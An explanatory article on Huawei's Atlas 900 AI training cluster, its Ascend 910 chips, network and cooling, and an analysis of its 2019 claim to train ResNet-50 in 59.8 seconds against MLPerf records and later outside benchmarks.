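# Huawei's Atlas 900 AI training cluster and its 2019 speed claim

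## What Huawei announced in September 2019

The Atlas 900 is a computer cluster for training artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Chinese technology company Huawei built it from 1,024 of its own Ascend 910 processors. Huawei launched it on 18 September 2019 at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai, and called it "the world's fastest AI training cluster". During training, a model learns from examples. This can take days or weeks on one chip, and a cluster shortens it by dividing the examples among many chips.

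Ken Hu, Huawei's deputy chairman, presented the machine. In its launch release, Huawei (2019) based its claim that the cluster was the fastest on one test, in which it trained the image-recognition network ResNet-50 in 59.8 seconds. Hu also showed an astronomy demonstration. According to the transcript *Live From Huawei Connect 2019 Day 1 Keynote*, the Atlas 900 took 10.02 seconds to search a map of more than 200,000 stars for those with a particular feature, a task that would have taken an experienced scientist 169 days. Because this compares the cluster with a person, it is of little use for judging how the cluster compares with other computers.

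Huawei would not sell the processors on their own. Instead, it would rent out their computing power through Huawei Cloud and supply partners with boards and cards to build into their own equipment. Hu said in *Live From Huawei Connect 2019 Day 1 Keynote* (2019) that the Atlas 900 was already running on Huawei Cloud, and invited people in the hall to scan a code and try it. Universities and research institutes would get a large discount. Huawei had a commercial reason to push the cloud service because it ranked fifth in the Chinese market in early 2019, with a 5.2 percent share, according to Sixth Tone's *Huawei Goes All-In on Computing Power To Rival Google, Amazon* (2019). The restriction on sales applied only to bare chips. The analysis firm TechInsights dates the first shipments of Ascend 910 cards and servers to early 2020, and *Computational Performance and Energy Efficiency of ARM based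 HPC servers* lists one of the eight-chip servers at a research institute in Frankfurt.

Huawei had promised much of this a year earlier. In *Huawei Connect 2018 Day 1 Keynote Live* (2018), Eric Xu, then the company's rotating chairman, announced an "Ascend Cluster" of 1,024 Ascend 910 chips with 256 PFLOPS of computing power. (A PFLOPS is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and a TFLOPS is a thousandth of that.) Xu said it would reach the public cloud in the second quarter of 2019. Techzine's *Huawei competes with Nvidia and Google with its own AI chips* added a memory figure of 32 TB and rightly complained that Huawei had not said what numerical precision the performance figure assumed. The trade publication DCD (2018) quoted Xu as saying the chips "are not for sale". So the September 2019 announcement added the name, the speed test and the news that the cluster was running, nearly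 three months after the promised quarter had ended.

### How the chips share the work

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the network, measure the error, and compute a gradient, which shows how much a small change in each parameter would change the error. They then adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

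In data-parallel training, which is common when the network fits on one chip, every chip holds a full copy of the parameters and processes its own share of the batch. With N chips, chip i computes a gradient g_i, and the chips exchange gradients until each has the average, (g_1 + … + g_N)/N. Each chip then applies the same update before the next step begins, so the copies stay identical.

The exchange of gradients limits scaling, as some rough figures show. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so at 16 bits each a gradient takes up about 50 MB. With a standard averaging method, each chip sends about twice that amount, which takes 8 milliseconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. In a second release, Huawei (2019) gave the speed of a single Ascend 910 card as 1,802 images per second, so 32 images take about 18 milliseconds. If the same batch is spread over twice as many chips, each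 processes its 16 images in 9 milliseconds, but the exchange still takes about 8. Software can do part of the exchange during the computing, by sending the gradients of some layers while the chip is still working on others, but this helps less as each chip's share of the batch shrinks, because there is less computing time to overlap with the exchange.

Huawei's chip designers described the same difficulty in terms of bandwidth. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), their slides on the chip's architecture, lists data rates of 2,048 TB per second at the arithmetic units, about 1 TB per second from the chip's main memory, 50 GB per second between chips in one server and 10 GB per second between servers. The rate between servers is some 200,000 times lower than the rate at the arithmetic units.

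### The chip and the server

The Ascend 910 has 32 cores of a design that Huawei calls Da Vinci. Each core contains a scalar unit for control, a vector unit, and a "cube" unit that does most of the work in training. The cube multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices of 16-bit numbers (the FP16 format) in one clock cycle, which requires 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiply-adds. By convention a multiply-add counts as two operations, and TechInsights gives the clock speed as 1.0 GHz. The peak is therefore

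32 cores × 4,096 multiply-adds × 2 × 10^9 cycles per second ≈ 262 TFLOPS.

Huawei advertises 256 TFLOPS. The difference comes from rounding, because Liao and colleagues list each of the 32 cores at 8 TFLOPS, while the exact product is 8.19. The rating is thus a maximum that can be calculated from the design without running a program, and it is reached only if every multiplier is busy in every cycle.

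Four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor hold 32 GB in total, with a bandwidth of about 1.2 TB per second. This capacity matches the 32 TB Techzine reported for 1,024 chips. The package also contains 16 general-purpose Arm cores, enough to run an operating system, and a separate die for input and output. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the main die on a 7-nanometre process.

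Outsiders have confirmed some of this. Tom's Hardware described photographs of the bare die that show the 32 cores, and *Computational Performance and Energy Efficiency of ARM based HPC servers* (2024) lists 32 cores and 32 GB for the chips in the Frankfurt server. Sources differ on the power figure. At the chip's launch in August 2019, Huawei (2019) announced a maximum of 310 W, well below the 350 W it had planned. TechInsights reconciles the two figures by assigning 310 W to the chip and 350 W to the complete accelerator card. But *DaVinci*, a later Huawei slide deck (Zhan Xu, 2020), gives 300 W on one slide and "up to 350W" on another.

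The Atlas 800 server holds eight of these chips. Huawei's 2020 data sheet, *Atlas AI Computing Solution*, also lists four of the company's Kunpeng 920 general-purpose processors, eight network ports of 100 gigabits per second, a maximum power draw of 5.6 kW, and a case height of 17.5 cm.

### The network

Three kinds of link carry data through the machine:

- HCCS, Huawei's proprietary bus, connects Ascend chips inside a server. Each chip has three HCCS ports of 30 GB per second, enough to join four chips so that each has a direct line to the other three.
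- PCIe 4.0, an industry standard, connects the Ascend chips to the Kunpeng processors at twice the rate of PCIe 3.0. (Zhan Xu's slides list only PCIe 3.0 for the chip, another of the small conflicts in Huawei's documents.)
- RoCE, short for RDMA over Converged Ethernet, connects the servers. It lets one machine write directly into another's memory without occupying the processor at the far end.

Huawei's *Unveiling Technologies of Atlas 900* describes a dedicated 100-terabit-per-second network between servers, used for synchronising parameters. A cluster of 128 servers with eight 100-gigabit ports each would have 102.4 terabits per second, so Huawei had in mind a cluster of that size, which holds 1,024 chips.

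RoCE works badly when switches drop packets, which happens when too much traffic arrives at once. Huawei states that losing one packet in a thousand halves a network's throughput, and that losing 2 percent brings the network down. To prevent this, its CloudEngine switches run an algorithm called iLossless, which predicts congestion from current traffic and adjusts the flow beforehand. Huawei makes the very strong claim that this gives zero packet loss and full throughput "in any scenario". It cites tests by the Tolly Group, which found a 30 percent gain in service performance over traditional Ethernet, but presents them as tests of its data-centre network in general, not of the Atlas 900. The article also needs some caution as a technical source, because it puts an ImageNet training run at about 10 billion operations, which a single Ascend 910 would finish in 40 microseconds at its peak rate.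 Ten billion is closer to the number needed to pass one photograph through the neural network.

The switch model is also uncertain. Huawei names the CloudEngine 16800 in that article, while Yicai Global's *Huawei Unveils the World's Fastest AI Training Cluster Atlas 900* (2019) names the CloudEngine 8800. A large network could well use both. The Yicai article reads like company copy and has the fullest specifications from launch week.

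Huawei also claims a linearity above 80 percent, for instance on its product page, *Atlas 900 AI Cluster*. Linearity is the cluster's actual speed as a share of the speed of one chip multiplied by the number of chips, so at 80 percent 1,024 chips do the work of about 819. The claim seems plausible. On the rough figures above, with 32 images per chip, reaching 80 percent would require the software to overlap nearly half of the exchange with computation. But linearity depends heavily on the model and the batch size, and Huawei doesn't say which ones its figure is for.

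### Multiplying out the headline figures

At 256 TFLOPS per chip, the peak performance of the cluster and its parts is as follows.

| Unit | Ascend 910 chips | Peak in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 8 | 2.05 PFLOPS |
| Cabinet | 64 | 16.4 PFLOPS |
| Cluster as launched | 1,024 | 262 PFLOPS |
| Largest advertised cluster | 4,096 | 1,049 PFLOPS |

Huawei rates the launched cluster at 256 PFLOPS rather than 262 because it counts 1,024 TFLOPS to the PFLOPS instead of 1,000. Liao and colleagues do the same when they multiply 2,048 chips by 256 TFLOPS and write 512 PFLOPS. This convention lowers both figures by about 2 percent, a harmless discrepancy.

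Huawei's product page, *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)*, advertises "256 to 1024 PFLOPS" from "thousands" of processors. By the same counting, that range corresponds to between 1,024 and 4,096 chips. Hu had also spoken of thousands on stage. Yicai Global reported that the cluster Huawei had deployed on its cloud and used for the speed test had 1,024 chips, and Sixth Tone gave the same number. "Thousands" probably describes how far a customer could extend the product, while 1,024 is the size of the cluster that existed. Quoting 1,024 PFLOPS for the cluster that ran the speed test therefore overstates its computing power by a factor of four.

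Huawei also equates the cluster with 500,000 personal computers. Dividing 256 PFLOPS by 500,000 gives about 0.5 TFLOPS per PC, roughly the peak of a four-core desktop processor of the time in 32-bit arithmetic. If Huawei calculated the number this way, it compared 16-bit operations with more demanding 32-bit ones, which overstates the cluster's advantage. The upper end of the range would imply 2 TFLOPS per PC, so the comparison presumably refers to the 1,024-chip machine.

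The 2019 machine is best rated at 256 TFLOPS per chip, although later documents give higher ratings for what Huawei still calls the Ascend 910. The 2020 data sheet lists a "Pro" version of the training card at 280 TFLOPS, and in a server data sheet Huawei (2021) claims 2.56 PFLOPS for eight chips, or 320 TFLOPS each. With the same 32 cores, 320 TFLOPS would require a clock of about 1.2 GHz or a different way of calculating peak performance. The calculation may have changed, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that part of the higher peak of a successor chip, the 910B, appears to come from such a change. The 2020 data sheet is also inconsistent, giving 20.48 PFLOPS for a 64-chip cabinet, again 320 TFLOPS a chip, but only 1,000 PFLOPS for 4,096 chips, when the cabinet figure implies about 1,300.

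### Cabinets, power and cooling

Huawei gave the cluster's physical size in the second day's keynote, which it credits to Hou Jinlong, the president of its cloud and AI products. According to the machine transcript *Live From Huawei Connect 2019 Day 2 Keynote* (2019), the Atlas 900 delivered its 256 PFLOPS from 16 cabinets drawing 736 kW in total, or 64 chips and 46 kW per cabinet. The server specification supports the power figure, since eight 5.6 kW servers draw 44.8 kW, leaving a little over 1 kW per cabinet for everything else. The Ascend chips, at 310 W each, account for less than half of the total power.

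Air cannot easily carry 46 kW out of one cabinet, so Huawei cooled the cluster with liquid, which it claims removes more than 95 percent of the heat. In the keynote, Huawei said the alternative would take 128 cabinets of Ascend hardware. With 1,024 chips, each cabinet would hold one eight-chip server, which is consistent with the 8 kW air-cooled cabinet that Yicai Global uses as the baseline for a 79 percent saving in floor space. Much of the advertised space saving therefore comes from the cooling, and it depends on how few servers each air-cooled cabinet is assumed to hold.

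Huawei's *Diversified Computing Cluster Solution* lists each cabinet's power consumption as 46 kW. The company's *Atlas 900 AI Cluster* page gives 50 kW per cabinet, but this is how much heat the cooling system can remove, which leaves a sensible margin above the cabinet's consumption.

The conflict over power usage effectiveness (PUE) is harder to resolve. PUE is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that goes to its computing equipment; a value of 1.0 would mean that cooling and power conversion used no energy. Huawei promises a PUE below 1.15 in the *Diversified Computing Cluster Solution*, but Yicai Global's launch text and another edition of Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution* give a figure below 1.1. For a cluster drawing 736 kW, the two limits allow an overhead of about 110 kW and 74 kW respectively. PUE also depends on the building and the climate, and Huawei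 ties neither limit to a measurement at a named site.

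## The 59.8-second training claim and how it was received

Yicai Global gave the fullest description of the 59.8-second run. The cluster trained ResNet-50 v1.5, a slightly modified version of the network, on ImageNet-1k, a set of 1.28 million labelled photographs, and reached an accuracy of 75.9 percent. Accuracy presumably means the share of photographs in a separate test set for which the network's top-ranked label is correct. MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI training, used the same network version, photographs and accuracy target in its 2019 round, so Huawei seems to have copied MLPerf's task. But Huawei ran the test itself and did not enter that round.

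The description doesn't include the code, the logs, the number of runs or the batch size, which is the number of photographs the whole cluster processes between parameter updates. At least one competitor apparently couldn't find the batch size either. *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (Yamazaki, 2019), a talk given six weeks after the launch by a researcher at the Japanese company Fujitsu, compared the fastest runs and showed a question mark for Huawei's batch size.

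### What MLPerf requires

MLPerf has a rule for each of these details, as described in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019). Two runs with identical settings can need different numbers of epochs (passes through the dataset) to reach the same accuracy, because the parameters start at random values and the photographs arrive in random order. For image tasks, MLPerf requires five runs, drops the fastest and the slowest, and averages the other three. The aim is for 90 percent of results from one system to fall within 5 percent. On its *MLPerf Training* page, MLCommons, which now runs the benchmark, puts the remaining uncertainty for image tasks at very roughly 2.5 percent either way. If 59.8 seconds was the best of many attempts, a typical run might have taken a few seconds longer. Huawei would probably still have held the record, since the next best time it cited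 was over 70 seconds.

Under the rules since 2019, the clock has also started only when the system first touches the training data, so the time to set up the machine doesn't count. This matters a lot when the whole run takes about a minute. *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues, 2019), the paper that preceded the talk, includes the log of a 74.7-second run timed under the older rules, which counted start-up. According to the time stamps, 6.0 seconds passed before the training loop began, so the run would have lasted about 68.6 seconds without start-up. Without Huawei's log, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 59.8 seconds needs a similar correction or calculate it.

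Entrants must publish their code and logs, and MLPerf reviews each entry before releasing the results. In its closed division, entrants must train an equivalent model in an equivalent way and may adjust only a short list of settings, including the batch size. Its open division allows other models and training methods.

Batch size is the most important of the missing details. A bigger batch gives each chip more work between exchanges of gradients, but the network then needs more epochs, so a cluster can process more photographs per second and still finish later. In MLPerf's first round, according to Mattson and colleagues, ResNet-50 took about 64 epochs with a batch of 4,000 photographs and could take more than 80 with 16,000.

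MLPerf's published results are also a selection, because entrants may withdraw a result before publication. David Kanter, who co-chaired the group for a related MLPerf benchmark, told The Register (2019) that entrants need this option in case they find a mistake they cannot fix. Still, anyone with the hardware can rerun the code behind the published results.

### Which record Huawei beat

Training times for ResNet-50 had been falling fast. In 2017 Facebook needed an hour on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for training. Tencent later took 6.6 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, and Google took 1.8 minutes on 1,024 of its own TPU v3 chips. In spring 2019 Fujitsu took 74.7 seconds on 2,048 Nvidia V100 GPUs.

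MLPerf published its second round, v0.6, on 10 July 2019. According to its announcement in HPCwire (2019), the round raised the ResNet-50 accuracy target from 74.9 to 75.9 percent and allowed LARS, which sets the size of parameter updates separately for each layer so that training still works with very large batches. The table compares the leading runs with Huawei's. The times come from the companies, and most of the accuracies and batch sizes come from *Extremely Accelerated Deep Learning* (Tabuchi, Kasagi and colleagues), a summary of Fujitsu's second run.

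| Run | Chips | Batch size | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu, spring 2019 | 2,048 V100 | 81,920 | 74.7 s | 75.08% |
| Nvidia, MLPerf v0.6 | 1,536 V100 | 55,904 | 80 s | 76.97% |
| Google, MLPerf v0.6 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 32,768 | 76.9 s | 76.28% |
| Fujitsu, MLPerf v0.6 | 2,048 V100 | 86,016 | 70.4 s | 76.10% |
| Huawei, September 2019 | 1,024 Ascend 910 | not published | 59.8 s | 75.9% |

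The "previous world record" was Fujitsu's 70.4 seconds, but two other figures are in circulation. Yicai Global's long article gives 70.2 seconds for the faster of two rivals. Tabuchi and colleagues list their time rounded to 1.17 minutes, which converts back to 70.2 seconds. The same rounding turns Google's 76.9 seconds into the 76.8 that the article gives for the other rival. A shorter Yicai Global story from launch day gives 69.8 seconds, which is 59.8 plus the "10 seconds" by which Huawei said it had beaten the record. The true margin was 10.6 seconds, or 15 percent. The long article also gives 15 percent but wrongly calls it the margin over the slower rival, which was actually 22 percent.

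Fujitsu's run was almost certainly in the open division. AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* reported that only Google, Nvidia and Intel had entered the closed one. In *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods*, Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues (2019) claim the closed-division record for Google's 76.9 seconds, which they could not have done if Fujitsu's faster run had been in that division. It was not because, according to Yamazaki's slides, Fujitsu followed the closed rules "except for tuning six hyper parameters", which are settings that engineers choose before training. This is a small departure, so it seems fair to count the run as the record.

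Two other runs were faster than Fujitsu's but may have come after Huawei's. Kumar and colleagues also trained the network in 67.1 seconds on the same 1,024 TPU chips by adjusting a setting that closed-division entrants may not change. *ABCIを活用した大規模分散学習への取り組み* (Tanaka, 2020), a talk on Sony's large-scale training work, gives a time of 68 seconds without a clear date. If either run came before September 2019, Huawei's lead shrinks to 7 or 8 seconds.

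Huawei had already competed publicly in DAWNBench, an earlier Stanford University contest that also ranked systems by time to train and collected source code. The Stanford DAWN results table lists a May 2019 Huawei Cloud entry that took 2 minutes 43 seconds on 128 Nvidia V100s. Five months earlier, Huawei Cloud had needed 9 minutes 22 seconds on the same number of V100s, so its engineers were clearly good at speeding up this kind of training. But the May entry ran on Nvidia chips, so it isn't evidence about Huawei's Ascend chip. Its time also isn't comparable with the 59.8 seconds, because DAWNBench used a different accuracy measure and allowed changes to the model and training method.

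### Whether the time is plausible

In July 2019 Karl Freund, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told HPCwire that no production-ready chip could compete with Google's and Nvidia's in training. He thought that even a company with such a chip by the end of the year would need another year to tune a thousand-chip system for these benchmarks. Huawei announced its run two months after Freund's comments. The timing is some reason for suspicion, although Huawei had been planning a cluster of this size since at least 2018.

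The speeds that Huawei later published for single chips allow a better check. MindSpore's *基准性能* ("benchmark performance"), a page from the project behind Huawei's training software, gives 1,787 photographs per second for one Ascend 910 that processes 32 at a time. MindSpore's *Benchmarks*, for a later version of the software, gives 2,115 per second with 256 at a time. At a linearity of 80 percent, 1,024 chips could get through the following number of epochs in 59.8 seconds:

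1,787 × 1,024 × 0.8 × 59.8 ÷ 1.28 million ≈ 68 epochs

2,115 × 1,024 × 0.8 × 59.8 ÷ 1.28 million ≈ 81 epochs

Google's MLPerf run needed 72.8 epochs, which is within this range. The lower speed is probably the better guide. With 32 photographs on each of 1,024 chips, the batch is 32,768, exactly the size Google used. With 256 on each chip it would be 262,144, and Tanaka reports that Sony needed 150 epochs to reach 76 percent accuracy with a batch half as large. (Some of the gain from 1,787 to 2,115 may come from better software, which would help at any batch size, but Huawei may not have had that software in 2019.)

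At the lower speed, fitting 72.8 epochs into 59.8 seconds on 1,024 chips requires a linearity of about 85 percent. The lost 15 percent has to cover gradient exchange and any pauses to check accuracy. Yamazaki and colleagues measured 77 percent on twice as many chips, and the reported figure for MindSpore is 94 percent on 16. A result of 85 percent would therefore be very good but believable, and it fits Huawei's own claim of "above 80 percent". If Huawei's engineers had adjusted the setting that Google's did for the 67.1-second run, which took only 64 epochs, 75 percent would have been enough.

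It is also possible to estimate how hard the chips were working.

 Passing one photograph through ResNet-50 takes about 8 billion operations, and training on it takes about three times as many, because the chip must also compute the gradients. For 72.8 epochs this comes to

24 billion × 1.28 million × 72.8 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 operations.

BenchCouncil's *HPC AI500 Ranking, Image Classification, Free Level, July 2, 2020* (2020) supports this. Its performance figure for Fujitsu's first run implies about 2.5 × 10^18 operations for 90 epochs, or 2.0 × 10^18 for 72.8 epochs. Huawei's *The Technologies Behind the World's Fastest AI Cluster* (2020) gives "ten billion" operations, which is therefore too low by a factor of about 200 million.

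The training work averaged about 37 PFLOPS over the 59.8 seconds, or 14 percent of the cluster's peak. Most of the loss occurs inside the chips, since even a single Ascend 910 processing 1,787 photographs per second uses only about 17 percent of its peak. Some steps in the neural network are limited by how fast a chip can move data, so extra multipliers don't speed them up. Nvidia describes one such step, batch normalisation, as a bottleneck on its own GPUs. By the same estimate, Google's run used about a quarter of its cluster's peak of 107 PFLOPS. Huawei finished 17 seconds sooner than Google with the same number of chips, but its cluster had well over twice the peak performance.

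### What "fastest" can mean

The Atlas 900 was not the world's fastest cluster by peak performance. Fujitsu ran its tests on the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), a Japanese supercomputer that has over 4,300 V100 GPUs, according to Nvidia. At 125 TFLOPS each in FP16, they have a combined peak of about 540 PFLOPS, roughly twice that of the Atlas 900. Fujitsu used 2,048 of them, with a peak of 256 PFLOPS. Huawei gave the same rating for its 1,024 Ascend chips, so the two record runs used almost equal computing power on paper.

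Huawei may not have processed photographs any faster than Fujitsu, either. Yamazaki and colleagues report over 1.73 million photographs per second for their 74.7-second run, which took 90 epochs. Huawei's cluster could have completed 72.8 epochs in 59.8 seconds at only about 1.56 million per second. If it needed no more than about 80 epochs, it processed photographs more slowly than Fujitsu's and finished sooner because it had fewer to process. That would still be an advantage of the hardware, because with half as many chips, each twice as powerful, Huawei could keep every chip reasonably busy with a much smaller batch, and smaller batches need fewer epochs. But this explanation depends on the batch size, which Huawei did not publish.

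A cluster that is fastest at one task may be slower at another. In MLPerf v0.6, Google had the best large-scale times in three of the six tasks, including ResNet-50, and Nvidia had the best in the other three. Mattson and colleagues did not give MLPerf a single overall score because no weighting of the tasks would suit all users. Huawei's result supports a narrower claim, the fastest reported training of ResNet-50, but is not direct evidence of how fast the cluster trains translation or other kinds of models.

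### Press coverage and an award

Ken Hu anticipated that ten seconds might not sound like much. Verdict (2019) quoted him comparing it to a sprinter who finishes and has time to drink a bottle of water before the next runner arrives.

Several outlets presented "world's fastest" as Huawei's own claim. Verdict wrote of "what it claims is the fastest cluster", and Zhao (2019), in *Huawei Launches ‘World’s Fastest AI Training Cluster’* for the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global, attributed the claim to the company and put the phrase in quotation marks. The state broadcaster CGTN did the same in *Huawei launches 'world's fastest' AI platform* (2019). Global Times' *Huawei eyes computing sector, launches fastest AI training cluster* (2019) attributed the claim in its text but not in its headline. Others, including Yicai Global and The Business Standard's *Huawei releases fastest AI training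 cluster Atlas 900* (2019), repeated it as fact.

*Huawei Builds the World's Fastest AI Training Accelerator Cluster, Atlas 900*, from the technology site mashdigi, compared the 59.8 seconds with 2.2 minutes for Google's TPU cluster. Google had already cut its time to 76.9 seconds by July 2019, so the comparison made Huawei look more than twice as fast when Huawei's time was 22 percent shorter.

In Global Times, Jiang Junmu, chief writer at the Chinese telecoms news site C114, said that Huawei's move into computing was mainly an attempt to rival Google, and that computing power determines how much AI research a company can produce. Jiang did not discuss how Huawei had run the test.

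Fujitsu's reaction is more informative, because its engineers had held the record and knew how hard the task was. In the October talk, Yamazaki added Huawei's run to the list of records at 0.997 minutes, with an accuracy above 75.9 percent, and did not dispute it. This is mild evidence that specialists found the time believable, though listing a competitor's figure does not verify it. BenchCouncil's July 2020 ranking, compiled from papers and technical reports, omits the Atlas 900. The omission means little, because the ranking also lacks Google's and Fujitsu's MLPerf v0.6 times.

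In February 2020 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, gave the Atlas 900 its Tech of the Future Award. The winners' list from GSMA (2020) credits a panel of judges and mentions no benchmark or test, so the award adds no evidence about the cluster's speed. But Huawei wrote in its 2020 article that cutting the training time to under a minute had won it the award. The article lists earlier records only up to Tencent's four minutes in August 2018, which was for AlexNet, an older network with far fewer layers. It omits the later runs by Sony, Google and Fujitsu.

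## Refereed benchmarks and measurements by outside users

The Ascend 910 first appeared in MLPerf on 29 July 2020, in the v0.7 round, ten months after the launch of the Atlas 900. Unlike the 59.8-second run, these entries had to pass MLPerf's review and come with public code. But the largest Ascend system in the round had 512 chips, half as many as the 2019 cluster, so none of the entries repeated the record run.

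### MLPerf v0.7

According to MLCommons, the MLPerf Training 0.7 round had 138 results from nine organisations. Six of the round's 76 configurations used Ascend chips, according to ServeTheHome's *MLPerf 0.7 Training Results When Winners Only Apply*. Two were 512-chip systems in the closed division, one in the cloud category and the other in a category for research and internal machines. The other four were in the open division, which had only five results.

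All six trained only ResNet-50, one of the eight tasks. The early evidence on language models comes from Huawei. TechInsights cites a company test in which one Ascend 910 trained BERT-base, a small language model, at 210 sentences per second, about 25 percent faster than Nvidia's V100.

It isn't clear who submitted the Ascend results. ServeTheHome attributes them to Huawei, but *mlperf-v0.7* (2020), a post on a personal blog, lists the mainland Chinese entrants as Alibaba, Inspur and "Shenzhen*". Huawei is based in Shenzhen, but so are research institutes that use its chips. Either way, Huawei supplied both the chips and the software, MindSpore.

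By then Huawei had lost its 59.8-second record, which had stood for ten months at most. Nvidia trained ResNet-50 in 0.76 minutes, or about 46 seconds, using part or all of a machine with 2,240 of its new A100 chips. Synced's *MLPerf Training v0.7 Results Released* (2020) quotes Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, saying that Google could now train the network in under 30 seconds. Google also adopted the slogan when Naveen Kumar (2020), one of its engineers, announced the results under a headline about the "world's fastest training supercomputer".

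Reports on the round disagree about whether the Ascend 910 was faster than the V100, the older Nvidia chip that Fujitsu had used for its records. TechInsights found the 512-chip Ascend cluster 32 percent faster than a "similar" V100 cluster. ServeTheHome thought the Ascend might be slower per chip. It compared the 512 Ascend chips with a Google Cloud system of eight V100s and found that 64 times as many chips gave about 56 times the performance, or 88 percent of a V100's speed per chip.

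Both comparisons can be right, because chips lose speed when they work in large groups. According to TechInsights, a single Ascend 910 is 9 percent faster than a single V100 on ResNet-50. Without scaling losses, 512 Ascends would have been about 70 times as fast as eight V100s. They were 56 times as fast, or 80 percent of that. If TechInsights' V100 cluster also had 512 chips, it was about 56 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 42 times as fast as the eight V100s, or 66 percent of the ideal 64. So the Ascend was faster at equal size, and its apparent deficit in ServeTheHome's comparison comes from comparing a large system with a small one, as ServeTheHome noted.

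These percentages are rough, since the V100 systems differed in more than size. They also count the extra epochs that a large batch needs as a loss. Huawei's definition of linearity concerns only speed, so by that definition the Ascend cluster's linearity was probably somewhat above 80 percent. This is the best outside support for Huawei's claim of "above 80 percent", although at half the scale. The 59.8-second run would have required about 85 percent linearity on 1,024 chips if it took as many epochs as Google's 2019 run.

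Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Ampere A100 GPU Is Unstoppable, Breaks 16 AI Performance Records* also describes the Ascend as slower than the V100, but the article is unreliable. It reports that the chip finished "just one test in time", though the chip was entered in only one. It also gives a time of 33 minutes for a "dual" A100 system, although Nvidia's figure of 5.30 hours for one A100 implies that two would need more than two and a half hours.

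TechInsights puts the Ascend's score at about 90 percent of the A100's, with 512 chips on each side. The A100's rated peak is up to a quarter higher, so the Ascend cluster reached at least as large a share of its own rated peak.

ServeTheHome gives the Ascend result only as a ratio, from which the time can be roughly estimated. Eight V100s, each processing about 1,640 photographs per second, take 98 seconds per epoch. At the 64 epochs typical of small batches in MLPerf's first round, they would finish in about 104 minutes, and a system 56 times as fast would take a little under two. By 2020 entrants probably needed fewer epochs, so the true time may be closer to one and a half minutes. Doubling the claimed 59.8 seconds to account for half as many chips gives two minutes, or somewhat less with a smaller batch. The 2019 claim is therefore consistent with the later result, but the estimate is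 too rough to confirm it to within ten seconds.

### MLPerf v1.0

The next round, v1.0, came out on 30 June 2021. AIwire's *Latest MLPerf Results See Intel, Graphcore, Google Increase Their Presence Behind Nvidia* (Russell, 2021) reported one Chinese entry with Huawei hardware, a system with 64 Ascend 910 chips and Arm processors. The article lists the submitter as "PCL & PKU", which stands for Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, and Peking University.

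An outside institution put its name to this result, which makes the entry more independent than the company's own test. But the run used 64 chips, which would fill only one of the 16 cabinets in the 2019 cluster. It provides some evidence about the servers and software, but very little about a network that has to connect 128 servers.

The leading systems had meanwhile become much faster. Nvidia's *MLPerf v1.0 Training Benchmarks* lists 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, as the ResNet-50 record for commercially available systems. Google also entered its TPU v4, which did not yet count as available. The time for a single A100 fell from 318 minutes to 219 within a year. Nvidia credits much of its progress to software, along with faster memory on the chip. A gain that large on one model of chip is a reason not to attribute the difference between the 2019 Ascend time and results from later rounds to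 hardware alone.

### Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II

Peng Cheng Laboratory also runs the best-known Atlas 900 installation, Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II. It has 4,096 Ascend 910 chips in 512 servers, four times as many chips as the cluster Huawei launched and as many as the largest version it advertised. The commonly quoted speed of 1,000 PFLOPS is the sum of the chips' ratings, rounded down, not a measurement from running a program.

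Cloud Brain II also took first place in the November 2020 IO500, a ranking of storage systems. The list names it "Pengcheng Cloudbrain-II on Atlas 900", which confirms that it is an Atlas 900. The IO500 score is the geometric mean of the rate at which a system reads and writes data and the rate at which it handles file operations such as creating and finding files, so a system must do well on both to score highly.

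The Atlas 900's IO500 rankings are no evidence that it trains networks quickly. Fast storage helps training by keeping the chips supplied with data, but ImageNet-1k is only about 150 GB, and the servers in a cluster can hold it in memory between epochs. The rankings also depend heavily on the file system, which is software that other machines could run.

### AIPerf

A more relevant measurement came from the same laboratory. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed a benchmark for very large AI machines in *AIPerf* and ran it on one cluster of V100s and one of Ascend 910s. They worked at Peng Cheng Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and none worked at Huawei. Their largest run used 4,096 Ascend chips in 512 servers, so it almost certainly took place on Cloud Brain II.

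AIPerf has the machine design neural networks automatically. A main server hands out the work, and each of the other servers then repeats a cycle:

1. Its general-purpose processors take an existing network, starting with ResNet-50, and enlarge it by adding a block of layers.
2. Its eight AI chips train the new network on ImageNet.
3. It adds the network and its accuracy to a shared history, from which all the servers choose what to try next.

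From the fourth round of training, each server also tunes settings such as the batch size. The score is the number of operations needed for this training and testing, divided by the time taken. Ren and colleagues calculate the operations from the structure of each network rather than counting them on the chip, so the same method works on any hardware. For ResNet-50, they get 23.1 billion operations per photograph in training. Nvidia's profiling tool, which counts operations on the chip, gave a total about 5 percent higher.

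The 4,096 Ascend chips scored 194.53 PFLOPS on AIPerf, or 47.5 TFLOPS each, which is 19 percent of their rated peak. This is close to Huawei's reported MindSpore speed of 16,600 photographs per second on a server with eight Ascend chips, which works out to 47.9 TFLOPS per chip at 23.1 billion operations per photograph. The match is partly luck, since AIPerf also trains networks larger than ResNet-50. Still, it is good evidence that Huawei did not inflate its single-server speeds, and any estimate of whether 59.8 seconds was feasible depends on such speeds.

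AIPerf is much weaker evidence about scaling. Ren and colleagues report near-linear scaling on both clusters, but each server trains its own network, so only the eight chips within a server share gradients. The servers exchange little more than task assignments and results. In the 2019 run, all 1,024 chips trained one network and had to average their gradients at every step. AIPerf does not test averaging across servers, which is the hard part of scaling.

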